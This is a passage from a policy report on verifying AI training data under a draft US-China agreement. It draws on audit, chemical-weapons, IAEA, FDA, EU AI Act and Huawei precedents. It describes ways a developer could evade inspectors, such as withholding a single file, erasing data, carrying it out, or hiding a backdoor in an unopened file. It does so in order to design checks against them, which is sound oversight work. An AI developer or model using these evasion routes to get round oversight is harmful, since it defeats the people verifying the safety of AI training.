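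In October the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He met the head of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister in Beijing and watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). He was the first PCAOB head to observe inspections on the mainland, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). The location also matters because in 2022 China had insisted that the inspectors work from Hong Kong.

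### How far the parallel goes

The sequence of events suggests that the threat of a ban mattered. The memorandum and the pilot programme carried no such penalty and both failed, whereas China agreed to full inspections less than two years after Congress passed the Act. The Congressional Research Service thought the Act had probably prompted the agreement. Williams also credited Congress, though an official has an obvious reason to praise a law that strengthened her agency. More than 20 other authorities had reached agreements over the previous decade or so, most of them before the Act, so a threat of this size is not always necessary, but it probably was for a government with strong reasons to refuse.

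The United States could carry out its threat alone, because it controls its own stock exchanges. An oversight body for AI would have no comparable control. It could refuse to approve a training run in Shanghai or Texas, but it would need the host country's help to keep the chips switched off. China also needed American investors more than they needed Chinese shares. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead their coalition together, and neither government needs the other's investors to train a model.

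A penalty modelled on the trading ban would also be far too slow. In the two years before a ban, a developer could complete 26 runs the size of the example run, one after another. An uninspected company can still be delisted after two years, but by then a finished model may have been copied many times. Permission therefore has to come before training, as it does in the draft agreement.

The audit agreement handles evidence better than the November draft. That draft forbids inspectors from taking any data out, so an inspector who found nerve agent recipes in a developer's files would have nothing to show the Executive Council. Negotiators could borrow the PCAOB's exception, under which inspectors read sensitive items on the spot and keep copies only of what they need to prove a violation. The hospital group's patient records would then normally stay in the building. The rule would not protect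 a developer's data mixture, because an inspector can memorize it.

They could also borrow the PCAOB's way of testing access. The oversight body could publish its criteria for "sufficient" access, then start by requesting the kinds of data that a party had been most reluctant to show. If officials of the inspected state delivered the files, the inspectors should already hold fingerprints to check them against. The PCAOB had no such check, but it could ask the auditors who wrote the papers about any gaps. A right to question the engineers who assembled a dataset would let treaty inspectors do the same.

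Getting American officials to accept the PCAOB's terms for American companies would be much harder. China described the audit agreement as "reciprocal", but only the US side carried out inspections in Hong Kong. If the same terms applied to AI in both directions, Chinese officials could choose any of OpenAI's datasets without consulting anyone, read them without redactions, question its engineers and send whatever they needed to Beijing. Washington would almost certainly refuse. Negotiators who must grant whatever access they demand will probably demand less, and may prefer ways to answer a narrow question without showing anyone the data.

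*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for arrangements that both countries could accept. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November, three days before the reported date of the US-China dialogue. The paper draws on lessons from past cooperation and examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. The PCAOB did something similar when it broke "complete access" into three requirements. For the hospital group, "the data is safe" is too vague to check, but inspectors could test a claim that fewer than one document in 10,000 from each source contains a listed hazard.

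Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. Some of these methods are much less mature than others, and the paper calls for more research and testing, and for talks with public authorities and companies, to find out which methods both countries could accept.

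## Chemical weapons inspections and the protection of secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors employed by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into commercial plants and military bases. Its rules for protecting what they see there are public, unlike the text of the audit agreement. Member states have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under the inspectors' supervision, according to the Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*.

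Most inspections are routine visits to sites that a state has declared. A state that suspects another of cheating can also request a short-notice challenge inspection of any place the other controls. In both cases the inspectors want to know whether a site has anything to do with chemical weapons, and the host wants to keep everything else about the site secret.

### Why states fear inspectors

In 1991 the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts and much of its equipment. Iraq repeatedly accused it of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Some reports said the Americans had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling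 UNSCOM's leaders. The accusations also served Iraq's interests, because it had concealed weapons programmes from the inspectors. But any government that wants to keep inspectors out can now cite a real case.

Diplomats finished the Convention's text in 1992, before those reports, but several of its rules make such spying harder. According to *General Rules of Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state can reject any inspector the OPCW proposes without giving a reason, though it cannot remove someone from a team once it has received notice of an inspection. Inspectors may bring only approved equipment, which the OPCW keeps in its custody and the host may check on arrival. The host's representatives may watch everything the inspectors do. They also take the photographs and normally the samples, and they can ask for copies of all the information gathered.

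The Convention bars nationals of the accusing and inspected states from the team that carries out a challenge inspection. The accusing state may send an observer, whom the host can refuse, but the final report must then record the refusal. The November draft, by contrast, would require an American and a Chinese inspector at every facility. Negotiators could make those two inspectors observers and let international staff read the data. But then neither government could analyze a rival's data itself, and Scher and colleagues expected both to insist on doing so.

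These rules do not stop an inspector from memorizing things. Inspectors also have much of the legal protection of diplomats, so the host may not search their papers, and they may write to headquarters in code. An inspector who had memorized a developer's data mixture could therefore send it out of the country in code. The New York protocol banned coded notes. A treaty on training data would have to choose between banning them to protect developers and letting inspectors communicate privately.

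### Three levels of confidentiality

Information is confidential if the state it came from designates it so, or if the OPCW's director-general judges that its release could do damage. In its policy on confidentiality, OPCW (2017) divides such information into three levels. The last column of this table is an illustration of how an oversight body might apply them to the example run:

| Level | Harm from a leak | Examples at the OPCW | Handling | Example run |
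|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the Convention | Routine confidential letters; less sensitive declarations | Marking, secure storage and a record of access | Declared FLOP and number of files |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection plans and reports; unpublished production methods | The same, and access only for a stated professional task | List of sources and filters |
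| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples; process diagrams; customer lists | The same, and written permission for each case, numbered copies and a continuous record of who holds them | Patients' records, data mixture and scoring programs |

The state that supplies information chooses its classification level, and the OPCW cannot lower that level without the state's written consent. If the state doesn't choose one, the director-general assigns a provisional level and consults the state. For documents that OPCW staff write, the author proposes a level and the director-general decides. Inspectors must treat any sensitive information they come across during a visit as Highly Protected unless the host specifies otherwise.

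A state would gain little by marking everything Highly Protected. The level determines how carefully staff handle an item, and a state may not use it to conceal a violation or withhold information that the Convention requires it to share.

The OPCW records which staff members had access to each confidential item and when. It also audits the records of access to computer files. Copying Highly Protected material normally requires the consent of a second, senior member of staff. A site can keep the most sensitive papers locked up on its premises and bring them out only during inspections, which would suit the hospital group's patient records.

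All member states receive each other's declarations and general reports on verification, but not everything inspectors see. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* prohibits staff from passing what they learn about a country to any other state. Article X of the November draft could divide information the same way. Washington and Beijing would receive the declared size of a run and the result of the inspection, and the data and the inspectors' working notes would stay at the facility.

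### What happens after a leak

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the Convention forbids them to disclose confidential information even after that. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before a new employee receives clearance to see its information. Managers also assess employees partly on how well they have protected secrets.

If a member state alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate. The director-general can restrict a suspect's duties or suspend their pay during the investigation, and must normally issue a progress report if it takes more than three months. Employees who broke the rules face discipline. Former employees can lose financial benefits and the chance to work for the OPCW again. In serious cases, the director-general can lift a person's immunity so that a national court can try them.

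Disputes between a state and the OPCW over a leak go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions. The commission tries to mediate, and if that fails, it can only make recommendations. However, two states in a dispute with each other may agree beforehand to accept its decision as binding.

The Convention also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret has no claim against the organisation. An AI developer would find this hard to accept, because its data mixture may be worth far more than any fine an inspector could pay. A treaty could require the oversight body to compensate developers for proven leaks, but payouts would probably be rare because such leaks are so hard to prove.

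### Managed access, from the fence to the file

Managed access lets a host hide things unrelated to chemical weapons, provided it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way. The steps are in Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

The accusing state first draws a perimeter around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. It may propose a different perimeter, but this must contain the whole of the original one. A larger perimeter keeps inspectors further away while the two sides negotiate. If they have not agreed 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's perimeter stands, but the host must still give access inside the original perimeter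 within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

For a dataset, inspectors would do better to draw the perimeter around machines, including every disk in the facility and every outside storage account that its chips can reach. Like a fence, this perimeter would enclose even things the host never mentioned. The perimeter could instead be a list of files with a fingerprint of each, but that would cover only the files the developer chose to put on it.

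While the negotiations continue, the host must record the vehicles leaving the site. Inspectors take over when they arrive and may check the vehicles, but not people or private cars. These rules suit chemical weapons, which are bulky and dangerous to carry, but the example run's training data would fit on a hard disk in an employee's bag, or could leave through a 10-gigabit internet connection in under two hours.

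The developer could also erase the data. The minimum notice and the 108 hours add up to five days, and overwriting 8 terabytes at the disk speed assumed earlier takes about nine hours. Fingerprints collected before the erasure would reveal the loss but not restore the files.

Before the inspectors enter, the host briefs them for up to three hours and can point out what it considers sensitive. The inspectors then write a plan of what they want to see, and the two sides negotiate access to each place. Part X lists measures the host may take, most of which have an equivalent for data:

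| Measure at a chemical site | Equivalent for a dataset | Problem with the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Removing files that are not training data | Inspectors have to trust the developer's sorting |
| Covering equipment with shrouds | Masking names, or withholding a file but giving its size and type | A covered machine still has a visible shape and pipes, but a withheld file shows almost nothing |
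| Logging off computers | Closing email and research systems, and leaving one isolated machine on | The evidence itself is on a computer |
| Letting inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms | Letting them choose a set number of files | A choice of 100 files out of 8,000 has a 1.25% chance of including any particular one |
| Testing samples only for listed chemicals | Running programs that answer yes or no for each listed hazard | A chemical has a fixed structure, but a recipe can be worded in countless ways |
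| Admitting a single inspector, in exceptional cases | Admitting a single reader | The other inspectors must rely on that person's account |

A host that covers something must make every reasonable effort to show that the covered item is not part of a violation. It might lift part of the cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The inspectors' report must assess how much access they had and whether it was enough to do their job, so there would at least be a record if the host hid a great deal.

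### The file that nobody may open

Managed access suits chemical plants because forbidden production is hard to confine to one room. Such production needs particular raw materials, ventilation and waste treatment, and inspectors may take air, soil and waste-water samples outside the perimeter. They can therefore learn a good deal about a room they are not allowed to enter.

Files don't necessarily leave such traces in one another. If the example run's data is in 8,000 files, reading 7,999 of them may reveal nothing about the last. That file would hold about 250,000 documents, a thousand times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. A developer with something to hide would put it in the file it planned to withhold. Selecting files at random would not help if the developer could withhold any file the inspectors picked.

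Any alternative to opening a file must therefore still involve examining that file. Inspectors could run an agreed program on it, or a reader whom both sides trust could read it and report only whether it contains a listed hazard. Both methods have the weaknesses shown in the table, but they are much better than an assurance based on the other 7,999 files.

A developer can also leave the disputed material out, which a chemical company usually cannot do. Dropping 80 of the 8,000 files would reduce its data by 1 per cent. A treaty could require developers either to let someone check a file or to remove it from the training run. The hospital group could not reasonably drop its patients' records, since they are probably the reason it wants to train a model, but it could let programs check them. If a developer did drop files, inspectors would need proof that the model was not trained on them.

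### Samples that may not leave the United States

The Convention allows inspectors to send samples abroad if they consider it necessary. At least two OPCW-approved laboratories must then analyse them. The United States does not allow samples taken on its territory to be sent abroad. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Convention, it attached conditions that bound the president. To meet one of them, President Clinton certified that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, according to govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997). The US Code, as published on govinfo, contains the same ban.

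The ban on sending samples abroad protects military and commercial secrets. A skilled chemist might learn something about a company's production process from a sample, as well as whether it contains a banned chemical. The host can ask OPCW inspectors to test only for listed chemicals, but it cannot watch what happens in a foreign laboratory.

The drawback is that other countries have to rely on laboratories inside the state under inspection. If an American company under suspicion tested clean, a government that already distrusted Washington would have little reason to believe the result. Supporters of the Convention believe this arrangement weakens confidence in verification and gives other governments an excuse to demand the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. They object for the same reasons to a law that lets the president block challenge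 inspections. The president can also reject an individual inspector as a risk to the country's "national security or economic well-being", and no court may review the decision, according to OpenJurist's *Title 22*.

The November draft would in effect extend the American restriction to every country, because inspectors could not take any data out. This would matter less than it does with chemicals, because an exact search of a file that matches its declared fingerprint should give the same answer on any working computer. Inspectors could run the search on both the developer's machine and one they had brought, much as the OPCW uses two laboratories. They could then leave their machine's disks behind, as OPCW inspectors may have to do with parts of their equipment that have picked up confidential information unrelated to the Convention.

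### Challenge inspections in practice

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect, although some accusations might have justified one. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. In April 2018, Syrian government helicopters dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still described such a request as "uncharted territory". According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, OPCW investigations found that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The investigators worked through special missions instead of challenge inspections.

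One common explanation is that requests are politically risky. The accuser must provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. If the host removes the evidence in time, the inspectors may find nothing and seem to clear the host. The host could also retaliate with a request of its own. Governments can also take milder steps, such as asking for clarification.

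The OPCW's Executive Council is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a challenge inspection. According to *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the council can stop a request only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. It can also consider charging the accuser for an abusive request. The draft AI agreement would make challenge inspections harder to start, because its council would have to approve each one.

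The full procedure for challenge inspections is therefore untested in a real dispute, and nobody knows how inspectors would respond if a host covered the room they most wanted to see. Routine inspections are a better guide to the data reviews in Article IV of the draft. For many routine visits, the OPCW and the host state sign a facility agreement in advance that covers which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they take samples and where confidential papers stay.

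The hospital group could settle the same points for its data before it rented any chips, with Canada signing on its behalf. The agreement could specify which files inspectors would read themselves, which files only programs would search, and who would examine a record that a program flagged. If the parties could not agree on a set of records, they would find out before 64 rented chips were sitting idle.

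## What has followed when access was refused

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, so none has been refused. North Korea and Iran have both refused nuclear inspectors, and the IAEA still does not know everything that happened at the sites it could not see. Regulators have more power over companies that need access to their markets. American law bars a drug from sale if its maker obstructs an inspection, and the EU can fine an AI developer that withholds information.

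### North Korea and the two waste sites

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, promising to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. North Korea's agreement came into force in April 1992, and it submitted its first declaration in May. According to an IAEA history of the case, the plutonium it declared did not match the waste from its nuclear work, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused.

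In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, which is used when routine visits and the state's explanations are not enough. North Korea refused that too, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, had passed a resolution on 25 February but had received no positive response by the end of March, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution* (1993). On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply.

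North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June and let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals, but it did not allow full inspections. By December, Blix had told the board that such limited checks no longer gave any meaningful assurance.

The worst loss of evidence came in May 1994, when North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its small reactor at Nyongbyon. North Korea maintained that this fuel was the first load since the reactor started in 1986. Inspectors wanted to examine the fuel to test that claim, because North Korea could have extracted plutonium from any earlier load, but the way the fuel was unloaded made the test impossible. The IAEA's board responded on 10 June by suspending all technical aid except medical aid. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA.

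A visit by former president Jimmy Carter eased the crisis, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors, and the United States agreed to arrange for new ones of a different type. The IAEA monitored the freeze for eight years. It also held 17 rounds of technical talks about the original declaration, without progress on the main issues. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

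Refusing the inspection lost North Korea some technical aid and led to an offer of reactors, which were never finished. The Agreed Framework usefully stopped known activity at Nyongbyon for years, but it left the two waste sites and the history of the fuel unexplained. An oversight body for AI might face the same choice between stopping a developer's next training run and finding out what data its last model was trained on.

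It would also have much less time. The board found non-compliance five weeks after its first resolution, which is quick for diplomacy but longer than the entire example run.

### Iran's missing records

Under a 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA had extra cameras in Iran, including in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped keeping its own commitments. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law requiring the government to suspend short-notice inspections, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*.

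In February 2021 the IAEA and Iran agreed that recording would continue for three months but that Iran would keep the footage. Iran would hand it over if the United States lifted its sanctions in that time and delete it otherwise, according to Axios' *UN nuclear watchdog reaches temporary agreement with Iran on inspections* (2021). The two sides extended the arrangement by a month, to 24 June. When it expired, Iran had not answered a letter asking whether recording would continue, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The two sides made another temporary deal that September.

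In June 2022, Iran decided to remove the extra equipment, including 27 cameras, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. Some of the cameras and their recordings went into storage in Iran under IAEA seal. Sanctions were still in place, and although the footage apparently still existed, the agency still could not watch it.

In September 2022 the agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, told the board that to close the gap, Iran would have to supply complete and accurate records, and inspectors would have to confirm that the stored recordings were also complete. He warned that even then, it would still be very difficult to match Iran's declared centrifuges with what the agency had known before February 2021.

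As a simplified example, suppose inspectors counted 1,000 centrifuges before the gap and Iran shows them 1,500 afterwards. If the workshops made 500 in the meantime, every centrifuge is accounted for, but if they made 800, another 300 are somewhere else. Inspectors cannot tell which is true by recounting the 1,500, because nobody independent saw how many were made. The agency could take a fresh inventory and monitor changes from then on, but it could not be sure that the inventory was complete. It later concluded that it would never recover its knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production and stocks for this period, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

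Reinforcement learning would create the same problem, because a model's attempts at its tasks are lost unless someone saves them. If a developer shut inspectors out for two weeks and kept no record, they could not recover the attempts afterwards, even with access to every file on its disks. A treaty should therefore require the developer to pause a run as soon as the record stops, instead of relying on a promise to fill the gap later. The Iranian recordings also show that, although a seal can reveal tampering, the state that holds the sealed box can still refuse to let anyone open it.

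### The finding of June 2025 and the position now

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully about nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran cancelled a September agreement on resuming inspections after ten weeks.

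The board put off reporting the finding to the Security Council three times before doing so on 9 September 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any sanctions, so AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) described it as largely symbolic. The American and Chinese vetoes in the November draft would create a similar weakness.

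Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the attacks. With further enrichment, this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the IAEA's measure, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms of it is still at one site but has not been able to check.

In mid-November 2026 inspectors had still not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards a return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections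 in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three operating enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. The draft agreement's Protective Actions carry the same risk. A strike on a data centre would probably stop a training run, but it could also destroy the disks and logs that would show what the run was for. If someone had already copied the model elsewhere, inspectors might never find out about the copy.

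### How American law defines obstruction

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much quicker remedy. Since 2012, American law has treated a drug as adulterated if the plant that made or stored it delays, limits or refuses an inspection, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. It is illegal to ship adulterated drugs across state lines, and the FDA can ask a court to seize them. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

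FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) explains what counts as obstruction. The guidance is not binding, and its four categories can overlap. The last column of the table below lists suggested equivalents for training data.

| Behaviour | FDA examples | Excuses the FDA may accept | Possible equivalent for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
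| Delaying | Refusing to agree on a start date; leaving the investigator in a conference room without documents | The plant wants the visit to coincide with its monthly production; records need translating or are stored elsewhere | Taking a month to load files that a disk can read in nine hours |
| Denying | Turning the investigator away; sending staff home and claiming that the plant is not producing anything | The plant is closed for scheduled maintenance when an investigator arrives unannounced | Falsely claiming that a cluster only runs finished models |
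| Limiting | Providing only some records; removing columns from a spreadsheet or locking it against searches | The investigator must first put on protective clothing or complete required safety training | Deleting the field that names each document's source |
| Refusing | Leaving an area locked; ignoring calls when staff are clearly at work | No specific examples | Withholding the password to an encrypted disk |

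Almost all of these excuses postpone an inspection or attach a condition to it, and none cancels it. A plant may insist that an investigator wear sterile clothing, but once the investigator is wearing it, the plant must let them in. Photography is a partial exception. A plant may be able to prevent photographs if it can document that they would damage its product, but the investigator can still look.

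The law also restricts what the FDA can demand. Inspections must take place at reasonable times, within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner. The FDA's inspection powers do not cover financial data, prices or most personnel records, so a company may generally hide these. Hiding something the FDA is entitled to see counts as limiting the inspection.

The draft agreement could define "sufficient" access in the same way. The oversight body would publish what its inspectors may request, the deadline for each item, and what they may not request. Access would be sufficient if the developer had met every request on time, or had given an accepted excuse and offered another way to answer. For the example run, the list might include a fingerprint of every file, 30,000 random documents from each source, a set of agreed searches, and an interview with the engineer who assembled the data. The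 hospital group could require inspectors to complete privacy training first, but could not use the training as a reason to keep them out.

Like the threat to delist Chinese companies, the American rule works partly because companies want access to a market. It also depends on the FDA being able to stop drug shipments even if the factory is in another country. An AI developer may not need to ship anything, since it can use a model inside its own building.

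### Access powers in the EU's AI Act

Article 74 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 already entitles national authorities to "full access" to the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, as far as they need it for their work. Such systems include many that help select job applicants, assess borrowers or diagnose patients. The authorities can use remote access where appropriate, subject to security safeguards. To see the source code, they must show that they need it and that the data and documents were not enough.

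The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 91 lets the European Commission request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, Article 92 lets it demand access to the model and evaluate it. Neither article explicitly mentions training datasets. The Commission could argue that they fall under "any additional information", but a developer could reasonably contest a demand for all of them. An authority checking a hiring tool therefore has a clearer right to the tool's training data than the Commission has to a leading chatbot's.

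The example run would probably fall outside the general-purpose rules, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough lower limit for such models. If the Canadian hospital group sold its model in Europe as part of a diagnostic device, the device would probably be high-risk and Article 74 would apply, but only after training. The Act does not require developers to get permission to train, so European regulators cannot stop a run by withholding approval.

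Article 78 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop high-risk systems themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises, and only officials with the right security clearance may see them. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

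Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or withholds access for an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which may be less than a head start on its rivals is worth. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is harder for a rich company to treat as a routine expense. National authorities impose the fines for high-risk systems under separate rules in Article 99.

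The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of fining power is too short a period to judge how developers will respond. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those duties apply, authorities will have few binding rules on training data to check under Article 74.

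### Denying permission without proving guilt

The four cases differ most in what someone has to establish before a refusal has consequences:

| | What counted as refusal | Who decides | How fast | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Rejecting a special inspection of two sites | IAEA board, then the Security Council | Five weeks from first resolution to finding | Loss of some aid, then a negotiated freeze |
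| Iran | Failing to explain undeclared material; later, keeping inspectors out | The same | Finding in 2025 on failures since 2019; referral 15 months later | No new UN sanctions so far; Western pressure continues |
| US drug law | Delaying, denying, limiting or refusing without a reasonable explanation | FDA, with the courts if it seeks a seizure | Adulterated status follows directly from the obstruction | The plant cannot lawfully ship its products |
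| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Missing, false or incomplete information; no access to the model | European Commission, subject to the EU's court | Deadline set in each request; a hearing before any fine | Fines; possibly withdrawal of the model |

The IAEA board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and, separately, that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had gone into weapons.

 

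In its second finding, set out in its report to the Security Council, the IAEA did not accuse North Korea of building a bomb. In November 1993, Blix likewise told the UN General Assembly that the agency had not asserted that North Korea was diverting material but could not rule it out, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

If inspectors have not seen enough to approve a training run, they can withhold approval without claiming that the data is dangerous. The US trading ban on Chinese companies similarly required proof that China had blocked inspections, but not that any company's accounts were false.

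Punishment needs more evidence, because many honest owners also have reasons to refuse. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 planned runs hide forbidden data, and that developers refuse inspection for 90 of them. Suppose also that developers refuse inspection for 5 per cent of the other 9,900 runs, or 495, because of privacy or secrecy rules. Of the 585 refusals, only 90, or about 15 per cent, would involve forbidden data. These numbers are invented, but they show that a refusal can greatly increase suspicion even though the developer is probably innocent. A 15 per cent risk is a good reason to withhold approval, but it is far too low to justify sanctions, let alone an attack on a data centre.

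A developer that refuses inspection and then cancels its run should face no further penalty. If it trains anyway, the oversight body can punish it for training without approval. The body would have to prove that the run took place, which records of the chips' use might show, but nothing about data it never saw.

Lying to inspectors is different from refusing them. If a developer falsely denies having a dataset, or deletes part of one before showing it, evidence can prove it. The EU can fine a provider for giving a misleading answer or for not answering, and American law makes refusing an FDA inspection an offence, in addition to the consequences for the drugs. A treaty could likewise punish deception even if the developer never started training.

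### When domestic law forbids disclosure

Hospitals and defence ministries may be unable to show inspectors their data without breaking domestic law, even if they have no violation to hide.

The IAEA has not accepted domestic law as an excuse. When Iran cited its new law in 2021, the agency replied that Iran could not change the relevant rules on its own and that the safeguards agreement had no procedure for suspending them (IAEA, 2021). It gave the same answer to the 2025 law. Its position follows the general rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that a state may not use its internal law to justify breaking a treaty.

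Iran also made a more serious argument, telling the IAEA in February 2026 that military attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency had withdrawn its inspectors for safety and acknowledged that the situation was unprecedented. But the danger does not fully explain the refusal. The attacks of June 2025 left 13 declared facilities untouched, and by November 2026 Western governments were citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning even to the damaged ones.

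For AI, the treaty should hold the state responsible for its laws, rather than the hospital or company that has to obey them. When it joined, each state could list its secrecy laws and agree on a substitute for direct access where each one applies. For patients' records, inspectors could submit programs, as OpenSAFELY's users do. A law passed later would excuse a refusal only if the other parties accepted it, which would remove the temptation to write a secrecy law to shield a particular dataset.

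Classified data is harder to inspect. The EU's rule for police and immigration authorities lets cleared officials read documents on site, but those officials work within the same legal system as the authorities they inspect. Neither an American nor a Chinese ministry would give the other country's inspectors clearance. If the two sides cannot agree on a substitute, the run should not be approved, but the refusal should not count as a finding that the ministry did wrong. The ministry could still train on data it was able to show inspectors.

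### Limiting arbitrary denials

Without a fixed standard for access, a developer who had shown 30,000 clean documents from every source could face a demand for 30,000 more while the chips sat idle.

The FDA guidance suggests a partial remedy, because it ties obstruction to a specific act. A treaty could likewise require the oversight body to name which request on its published list the developer had failed to meet. The developer could then answer that request and get a new decision within days. If the developer had met every request, inspectors could still deny the run because of what they found in the data, but not for lack of access.

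An independent panel should hear disputes about whether a request was on the list or an excuse was reasonable. The FDA first judges excuses itself, which is tolerable because American courts can review its decisions, but the draft agreement has no such court. The IAEA's board would be a poor model, since its members vote as governments and took 15 months to report a violation they had already found. Three experts from states with no stake in the training run could decide a narrow question much faster.

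The training run should stay on hold during the appeal, because a finished model may be impossible to recall, while a mistaken denial can usually be remedied with money and a later start. For the hospital group, two weeks of waiting would cost about $54,000 in idle chips, and the treaty could require the oversight body to repay that if the denial proved groundless.

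## Proving that the declared data trained the model

For years, engineers with British security clearance read the source code of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, but they could not confirm that Britain's networks ran that code. Treaty inspectors would have the same problem, because they could read every file the hospital group had agreed to show them and the group could then train its model on other files. A commitment fixes the data the inspectors saw, but it does not show that the model was trained on that data.

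### Huawei's source code in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It belonged to Huawei, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired an oversight board that reported on HCSEC every year, and a Huawei executive was the deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concerns.

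Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. People can read source code but can make little sense of a binary, so the centre's staff wanted to build each product from the code they had read and compare the result with the binary in use.

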